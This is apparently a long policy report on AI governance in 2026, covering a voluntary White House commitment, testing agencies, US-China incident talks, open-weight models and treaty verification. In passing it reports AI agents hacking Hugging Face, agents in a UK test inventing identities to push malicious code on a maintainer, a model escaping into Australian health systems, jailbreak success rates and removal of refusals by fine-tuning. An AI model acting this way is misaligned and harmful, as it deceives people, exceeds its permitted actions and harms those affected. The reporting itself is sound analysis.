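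### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump signed a two-page agreement with six companies at the White House, a week after telling the General Assembly that the Justice Department would watch AI. The agreement is formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign.

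Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems;
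3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The commitment covers training, so it goes further than the June order and would apply to an escape like the one in July. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

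The audit terms are weak. The auditor has to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough, so a company could pass with a poor filter that works as designed. The audit clause sets no rules for who may audit, how often audits must happen or what access the auditor gets. Auditors report to the board committee, and the four points include no duty to tell the government or the public.

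The board committee matters because companies can ignore internal warnings. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published the day the companies signed, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. A committee that heard such concerns directly could overrule the executives. It would be less independent at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power and can replace the directors.

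Trump described the commitment as "morally binding". No court can enforce it, and no agency can fine a company just for breaking it. A company that breaks it might damage its reputation or lose the president's favour, but only if the breach is discovered. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

A company could still get into legal trouble for falsely advertising its compliance. If it told customers it had an independent auditor when it did not, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. Anthropic, which has published a prospectus for selling shares to the public, could also be punished under securities law for false statements to investors. Companies can reduce both risks by promising little, and the wording of the commitment makes that easy.

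Trump told reporters that when people misuse frontier models, "I believe we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball pointed out that he didn't mention the FTC, which was already investigating two of the signatories. The CIA is an odd choice because Congress has denied it law-enforcement powers since 1947.

Supporters can reasonably defend the commitment as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive move towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Companies can change voluntary practices faster than Congress can amend a law, and Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the House's own earlier AI proposals obsolete.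 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Who the testers answer to

If companies are to police themselves, a government tester that publishes its findings becomes more valuable, because outsiders can compare them with the companies' own accounts. CAISSI has had trouble publishing them. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

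The report is consistent with an earlier one. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a story in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the centre.

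The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

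The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

Supporters of the arrangement argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. That is plausible, and its tests are useless if officials ignore them. CAISI was also never as independent as a court, since it has always been part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. But if Kratsios, who argues against global AI rules abroad, also supervises the people who measure the dangers, he has a stake in their results. Even if he never interferes, foreign governments have less reason to believe a reassuring finding.

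CAISSI appears to be publishing again. NIST lists several publications under the centre's new name, including draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. All the listed assessments of individual models since the 2025 renaming are of Chinese systems. American developers receive the centre's findings on their own models privately.

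### Audits and the power to block training

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes independent standards and audits. This would address the main defect of the Joint Commitment, under which companies both develop the standards and hire the auditors. An auditor can only compare a company's conduct with a standard, so if the companies write a lenient one, the public will learn little from even an honest audit.

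Financial auditing shows why an auditor's independence also matters. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors.

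The board's experience with China also supports the domestic-agency position. China had long refused to let the board inspect Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 Chinese officials let the inspectors in. The United States used access to its market, rather than a treaty, to get firms in a rival country inspected. AI auditing is harder because engineers know far less about what makes a frontier model safe than accountants know about what makes a set of accounts correct.

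Amodei wants the government to have more power. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

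Once a model helps design its successor, a hidden flaw could affect the new model before anyone outside the company has examined the old one. Tests before release miss this problem, but the proposed delay would give evaluators time to examine the old model first. A company that made two such advances in a year would wait a total of 120 to 180 days, although its staff could keep working with older models.

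Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The objection is serious because Anthropic's own practices would probably influence the rules, and Anthropic could afford to follow them more easily than a new competitor could. Congress could exempt small developers, but a challenger would lose the exemption and face the full cost of compliance just as it was catching up.

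Supporters of the plan can answer, as Rasser did about the June shutdown, that the current system already looks captured, since officials settled the August framework privately with the largest companies. A law would at least let competitors read the rules and challenge them in court. The wait would also constrain Anthropic itself, one of the companies most likely to have a much stronger model to use. These answers are good, but a power to block training would raise the same worry about favouritism as the June export order unless Congress required published criteria and quick court review.

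OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes a different case for federal involvement. It argues that private auditors could not replace the government because only the government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction. This seems right for biological weapons, where a realistic test may require information that no private auditor should hold. Private auditors are better suited to checking ordinary controls, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet.

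A drawback of Amodei's proposed wait is that American law can't make foreign developers observe it. He has also asked the Security Council for narrow international agreements. His domestic plan would be easier to maintain, and to defend in Congress, if China had a similar rule.

### How test results reach other governments

The United States has no general duty to tell other governments what it learns from testing American models. Under the June order, officials may share classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The NSA already exchanges intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so those governments may hear of a serious danger. Most other governments have no such channel. The June memorandum asks the State Department for a strategy to share findings with allies, but only findings about threats from foreign AI.

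Britain is the closest US partner in model testing. The American and British institutes tested models together before release in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how both have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, soon after its release, and NIST published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes can evidently publish together quickly without a treaty when the developer is Chinese.

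The British institute also tests American models on its own. During one of its tests that summer, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the institute's disclosure. Other governments therefore learned about American models from a British institute. They also learned that a government laboratory can itself create a cross-border risk, since contributors to an open-source project may live anywhere.

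Britain's access depends on developers cooperating voluntarily with its institute, and a company could stop if relations soured or Washington objected. A binding agreement could guarantee access, or at least require each government to share any finding of a danger to people in another country.

A wider group of institutes compares testing methods. The Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and its founding members included Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice. Common methods let a tester in Singapore understand and repeat an American result, but they don't require anyone to share results.

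One reason to refuse foreign testers is that a copied model is very valuable and could be misused. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways for outsiders to study data and AI systems without obtaining a copy. If its methods work on frontier models, a foreign institute could run its own tests while the weights stayed on American servers.

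## China, open-weight models and talks on incident notification

The Commerce Department was able to withdraw two Anthropic models worldwide in June because Anthropic kept them on servers it controlled. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. If a researcher found that it could help someone make a pathogen, neither Moonshot nor the American or Chinese government could recall the copies. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, would be just as hard to recall, but American officials can at least talk to Amazon before it publishes a model.

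The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and repair a filter, but with an open-weight model, the user controls all of that. Users can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as Pranav Gade and colleagues did in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Some newer models refuse few such requests to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

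Open models also help defenders, as they did in the year's best-known AI security incident, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his staff first tried to defend Hugging Face with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open model from China, as Roytburg reported.

### A few months behind

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, and Ergo about six months behind. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models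 on Cyber?* and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, so open models are further behind the laboratories' unreleased models. But the figures give a rough idea of how long an American restriction can keep a capability from becoming widely available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, a model that anyone can download will match Fable 5's hacking ability between about 9 December and 9 January. Even if Lutnick had never lifted the June order, it could not have kept that ability from Russian or Chinese intelligence for much longer than half a year.

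Half a year is useful if defenders use it to repair their software, but the repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six Firefox releases, before the fixes had reached users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Software makers will have to deliver fixes sooner after writing them, whatever the US and Chinese governments do.

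The US government has tested Chinese models mainly to compare them with American ones. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, reported that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI is supposed to promote American technology, which is a reason for caution, but SaferAI's result for a different Chinese model is consistent with its findings. These evaluations can inform buyers, but they don't change how a model behaves on someone else's computer.

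### What American agencies can reach

Washington's strongest tool is its control over chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while trying to build their own. A shortage of chips makes the next model slower and more expensive to train, and harder to provide to large numbers of users. Chip restrictions cannot withdraw a model that is already public, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

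The government can also refuse to buy or use Chinese models. Several federal departments kept DeepSeek off their devices in early 2025. That protects official data, but it doesn't stop criminals in other countries from using the models.

A third option is to act against companies that distribute the models in the United States, such as Hugging Face, the most popular site for downloading them. Under a 2019 executive order, Commerce can prohibit technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries and create undue risks. It used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, and could try the same with Chinese models. American businesses would then lose cheap models that many of them rely on, and courts would have to decide whether publishing model weights is protected speech. The weights would still be available from Chinese sites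 and from anyone who had already saved them.

Criminal law also applies when someone uses an open model to attack American computers, provided investigators can identify the attacker and some country will hand him over. A closed model's developer may have records of what the attacker typed, but there may be none if he used a downloaded model.

An American agency can influence how good the next Chinese model is, who uses it inside the United States, and what happens to some of the people who misuse it, but it cannot require a Chinese developer to test a model before publishing it. American officials would have to persuade the Chinese government to require that testing.

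### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump met Xi three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two governments set up a trade council.

AI became a formal subject of the talks on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, but that is true only of Trump's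 second term.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

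Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" among the summit's outcomes. The White House announced the same two things but called the subject super intelligence, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. These official summaries corrected an earlier account by analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, who wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

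CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese summary calls it AI throughout, which is a small reason not to read too much into either side's account of what the other accepted.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems". Pre-release testing is the part relevant to open-weight models, because no one controls them after publication. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing.

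On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He said the United States would not let anyone stifle it and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on reports from the White House press pool, has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean he opposed strict American laws too. "Globalist" seems more likely, because Trump had used the word at the UN and the Associated Press also reported it in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026).

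When Trump and Xi met separately that day, Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism. Trump told NBC afterwards, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but said they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

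The next day, Bessent described a firmer agreement. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. This is wider than the 2024 understanding, which covered nuclear weapons. Nine months earlier, the Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. But neither government has published a text. A person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds would count as "involved", and "major" could exclude most drone operations.

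By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate November session of the dialogue. The conversation in Shenzhen may have served as one, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Coalitions that leave out the other power

While the United States and China talk to each other, both are also recruiting other countries to their own AI groups. China presents its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. It includes no major Western democracy. The American counterpart is Pax Silica. The nine governments behind November's Paris declaration are closer to the United States than to China, but neither country signed it.

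A group can reduce a danger only if its members control the source. The developers who signed in Paris promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control. This promise does not cover open-weight models after release, and the Chinese government is not in the group to answer for the companies that publish the best ones. China's organisation could set rules for open models, but it would have little power to set them for the closed American models involved in the summer's break-ins.

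The motives on both sides are mixed. Open models win customers and goodwill for Chinese companies that American export controls have kept short of chips, and Xi gave up nothing by making his remarks about human control. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so China gains by looking like a responsible partner. Still, many countries want a technology that a foreign official cannot switch off, and after June they had good reason to. Bessent says that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. That lead also earns American companies a great deal of money, but he may be right that it helps with defence, because whoever has the better model can find software flaws first.

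In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. That sounds more open to binding rules than anything Trump has said. But China did not sign even the mild September leaders' call, and an authoritarian government with a large secret sector would object to inspectors at least as much as the United States would. Because the United States opposes binding rules, China has not had to say whether it would accept them.

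### Whether China would cheat

The most common American argument against a binding rule is that the United States would obey it and China would not. This concern is worth taking seriously because it has precedents. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectorate, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

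How much the United States would lose if China cheated depends on the size of the American lead and the kind of rule. A 30-day review before release delays each model by a month, but the delays don't accumulate, because the company can work on the next model in the meantime. If Chinese developers had no such review, a three-month lead would shrink to two months and stay there. A rule that slows development itself could do more damage to the lead. Amodei has proposed a wait before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. In a year with two such advances, the waits could total four to six months. The worry about China is reasonable for this kind of rule because, in the worst case, all of that time would be lost progress and a three-month lead would be gone within the year.

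An illustrative calculation shows what verification would change. Suppose a rule is worth 20 to the United States if both countries keep it. If China secretly breaks it and gets ahead, the United States loses 50. With *q* as the probability that China complies, signing makes sense if

20*q* > 50(1 − *q*),

so *q* must be above about 71 per cent. Few American officials would put it that high. Now suppose inspectors would catch a violation early enough for the United States to resume its own work and lose only 5. The threshold falls to 20 per cent. If the inspectors had only an even chance of catching it early, the expected loss from Chinese cheating would be 27.5 and the threshold about 58 per cent.

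Inspection also affects *q*. If China would gain 30 from a successful violation but lose 60 if caught, through lost trade and a renewed American effort, it would benefit on average from cheating only if the chance of detection were below one in three. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of violations and still deter it.

Chinese officials can make the same calculation about the United States. American companies have more computing power, so they could gain more from a secret project. The United States also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Withdrawing openly isn't cheating, but it gives a partner little reason to make lasting sacrifices. A rule that froze AI development in both countries would preserve the American lead, so China would want something in return, probably chips.

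Chinese developers face rules at home, though the argument also tends to assume they don't. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to file them with regulators and pass a security assessment. Officials scrutinize political content closely, and the assessment evidently did not make GLM-5.2 refuse dangerous requests. But it shows that Beijing is willing to delay its own companies for reasons it cares about.

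### What inspectors could check

Critics of the American position reply that states shouldn't rely on trust and can build verification before they need it. Researchers have worked out a fair amount of how verification might work. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and only a few companies can make the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give a log of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat parts of the run to check whether the snapshots match.

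Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one of those 10,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But the sample has to come from the declared list, and a government that means to cheat will leave some chips off it. Akash Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore adds other evidence, including satellite images, records of energy use, customs data, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories.

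In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. They also stressed that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical parts. Those parts would not be ready for a treaty next year, which is an argument for funding the research now. The United States can do that without accepting any obligation.

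This kind of inspection works for big training runs but much less well for small ones, such as retraining a published model to remove its refusals. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so any threshold based on chips would have to fall over time, and inspectors would eventually have to look at ordinary companies and universities. They would also miss a stolen copy of a model, which fits on a few disks, and they could not tell whether a model is dangerous by counting chips.

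One useful rule, a duty to test models before publication, would be easier to verify for open-weight models. The two countries' institutes could agree on the tests, and the developer would register a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After release, anyone could check that the published file matched, and foreign scientists could repeat the tests, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3 in July. China could not easily cheat on such a rule. A closed American model would be harder to check because outsiders can't examine the file. The rule would still depend on how both governments responded to a bad result, and repeating the tests after publication would expose a violation but not undo it.

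### What a warning can prevent

Supporters of the domestic-agency position can also argue that an international institution is unnecessary because the American and Chinese governments can talk directly. Companies in the two countries make nearly all the frontier models, and two governments can agree on more than 190 can. Washington and Moscow negotiated most of their nuclear limits this way. A bilateral arrangement also fits what Trump and Kratsios have said about sovereignty, since it creates no global body.

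One serious danger that an incident channel addresses well is a government mistaking an accident for an attack. If a test in California went wrong and hundreds of AI agents entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see what looked like skilled hackers working from American servers, and might well suspect American intelligence. A quick message saying that this was a company's mistake, with technical details to prove it, could stop them from retaliating. The details matter because a real attacker would also claim it was a mistake.

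A government can only notify another about an incident it knows about. OpenAI did not name its own models as the source of the Hugging Face attack until days after the victim had announced it. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned China during the attack, because it would have had nothing to report. China may be better informed about its own companies, because rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it may also be less willing to share that information.

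Neither government has said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what the recipient should do, EconoTimes found. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Shared criteria and limited exchanges are both sensible, and practice would help too. But the channel would be no use if either government treated answering it as a concession. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister and Beijing, which had its own complaint, declined.

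Notification can't stop a developer from running a careless test, and it is weakest against misuse of open-weight models. If someone uses a downloaded copy to attack a hospital, the developer doesn't know, so its government doesn't either. The two governments could usefully exchange the results of tests that find dangerous abilities before a model's weights are released. That would require an agreement on testing, which Bessent so far only expects to discuss.

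A channel between the US and China also leaves out other affected countries. An OpenAI model entered Australia's health statistics service during an exercise in June, and Anthony Albanese disclosed it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The agreement between Trump and Xi would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government sooner.

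A legal duty to warn also would not require the global regulator that the administration fears. In 1971, Richard Nixon's administration signed an agreement with the Soviet Union that required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. The binding agreement was only a few pages long and created no institution.

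## The Council of Europe convention and how a binding treaty uses national agencies

The Council of Europe's framework convention, the first binding treaty on AI, relies on national agencies to apply it. It covers how companies and public bodies use AI, so someone has to apply it every day. The 1971 agreement needed no institution because the two governments only had to contact each other.

The Council of Europe is a 46-country human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. A senior official told the Financial Times that the US saw "significant added value" in the Council's work on AI, according to Proto Thema.

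Article 26 of the convention requires each party to have at least one domestic body that checks whether the country is complying with the convention. The parties therefore have both binding rules and domestic agencies, although people often argue as if a country had to choose between them.

### What the parties promise

The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must cover privacy, discrimination, transparency and responsibility for harm, among other things. Parties must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights, but each party decides for itself whether to do so.

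The word "maintain" means that a country may be able to comply without passing a new law. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), existing measures may be just as sufficient as new ones. These measures can include general laws against discrimination, court rulings and guidance without legal force. This is close to David Sacks's argument that a "thicket of laws" already applies to AI. Britain's justice ministry took a similar view when the country signed, saying the treaty would enhance existing laws such as the Online Safety Act. It also promised to work with regulators, the Law Gazette reported.

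The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The drafters confirmed that the second option can include voluntary measures. Journalists covering the talks reported that the United States had wanted private companies left out, and letting each party choose was the compromise. If the US joined, it could probably offer the Joint Commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September as one of its measures.

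The treaty also excludes national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with other international law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would therefore fall outside the treaty, and the June export order probably would too.

Research on systems that nobody can use yet is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The convention might therefore cover an escape like that of the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's health statistics service, because health data involves privacy. The convention's research exemption is clearer than the one in the EU's AI Act, which lawyers are still disputing. But a party to the convention could respond to such an escape with voluntary measures.

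The national oversight bodies must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Government representatives meet in a conference of the parties to discuss how the treaty is working. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but it cannot inspect a company, fine a government or overrule a national agency. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method, and neither can take the other to court unless both agree.

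### One ratification out of five

The convention does not yet bind anyone. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no changes for this treaty in early November.

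The convention needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU does not count toward those three. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act. Norway has promised to apply the principles to companies in full, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The database shows no declaration by the United States, and its signature still stands. Under customary international law, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's purpose unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to join. Kratsios's statement that the US rejects global governance of AI arguably makes that intention clear, although he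 was not speaking about this convention.

### A complaint, step by step

Suppose the convention is in force and Norway has ratified it. A Norwegian town uses software built on an American company's model to screen applications for disability support. The software wrongly marks a woman's application as ineligible, an official accepts the result, and she complains to the national data protection authority.

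1. The authority first asks whether the treaty covers the decision. It does, because a public body made it. If a private insurer had rejected her, she would have the same protection in Norway because of its declaration, but perhaps much less in Ukraine.
2. She needs to know what happened. The treaty requires Norway to make sure that she can get enough information to contest a decision that AI "substantially informed". Norway decides what that phrase means, so a town could argue that its official made the real decision.
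3. She wants a person to look at her case again. Amoroso, in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, explains that "oversight" in Article 8 means supervision by institutions, such as auditors, and not a human check of each decision. The drafters did give human review as an example of a proper safeguard, but their report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.
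4. The authority investigates. If ministers cut its budget until it could not do its work, or ordered it to drop the case, Norway would be breaking a promise to other countries. Domestic law alone would not create that obligation.
5. The fault turns out to be in the American model. The treaty tells parties to exchange useful information "as appropriate", but it gives the authority no way to obtain documents from a developer in California. If the United States has not joined, it has no duty even to exchange information.
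6. The authority rejects her complaint. She can go to the Norwegian courts and eventually, under a different treaty, to the European Court of Human Rights. The AI convention has no court of its own.

She would get most of this help without the convention. Norway already applies the EU's data protection law, which gives people some rights against fully automated decisions. The treaty would add more in a country with weaker laws. Its most distinctive contribution is protecting the agency from its own government, at the fourth step.

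That protection would be awkward for the United States because, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. Other parties could therefore question whether the agency is independent enough to oversee the treaty. The drafters allowed for oversight from within government, provided it is sufficiently separate from the officials concerned. An American administration could argue that its courts provide that separation. In a 2018 case that involved no treaty, for instance, an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had adopted it without proper public notice.

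### How aviation standards become national law

Civil aviation has a more demanding division of labour. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control. Member states elect its council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object.

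An ICAO standard applies to American airlines only after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turns it into a domestic rule through its ordinary rulemaking, which can take years. From 2009, ICAO wanted airlines to have formal systems for finding and managing safety risks. The FAA required them of large American airlines in 2015, and of aircraft manufacturers only in 2024.

A country that can't or won't follow a standard may file a "difference", a notice to ICAO of how its own rules depart from the standard. It doesn't need permission, but when ICAO amends a standard, the country has 60 days to file. Other countries learn of the difference, and they have to accept the country's aircraft and pilots' licences only if its requirements meet the minimum standards. Its airlines can therefore lose access to foreign airports if the difference is large.

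ICAO also audits governments. Its auditors look mainly at the national regulator, including its laws, the training of its inspectors and whether it fixes the problems it finds. They audited the FAA in 2007. In 2015 they found that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them, and ICAO published a warning. ICAO could not ground Thai aircraft, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand replaced its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

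American officials therefore already use an international standard to judge foreign regulators. Under the treaty, the FAA can turn away a badly supervised airline on shared grounds that a Thai official can't easily dismiss as American protectionism. Kratsios's objection to AI governance by international bodies would apply to much of this system, since ICAO writes rules and checks whether governments follow them. But national inspectors carry out nearly all the inspections.

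### Where the comparison fails

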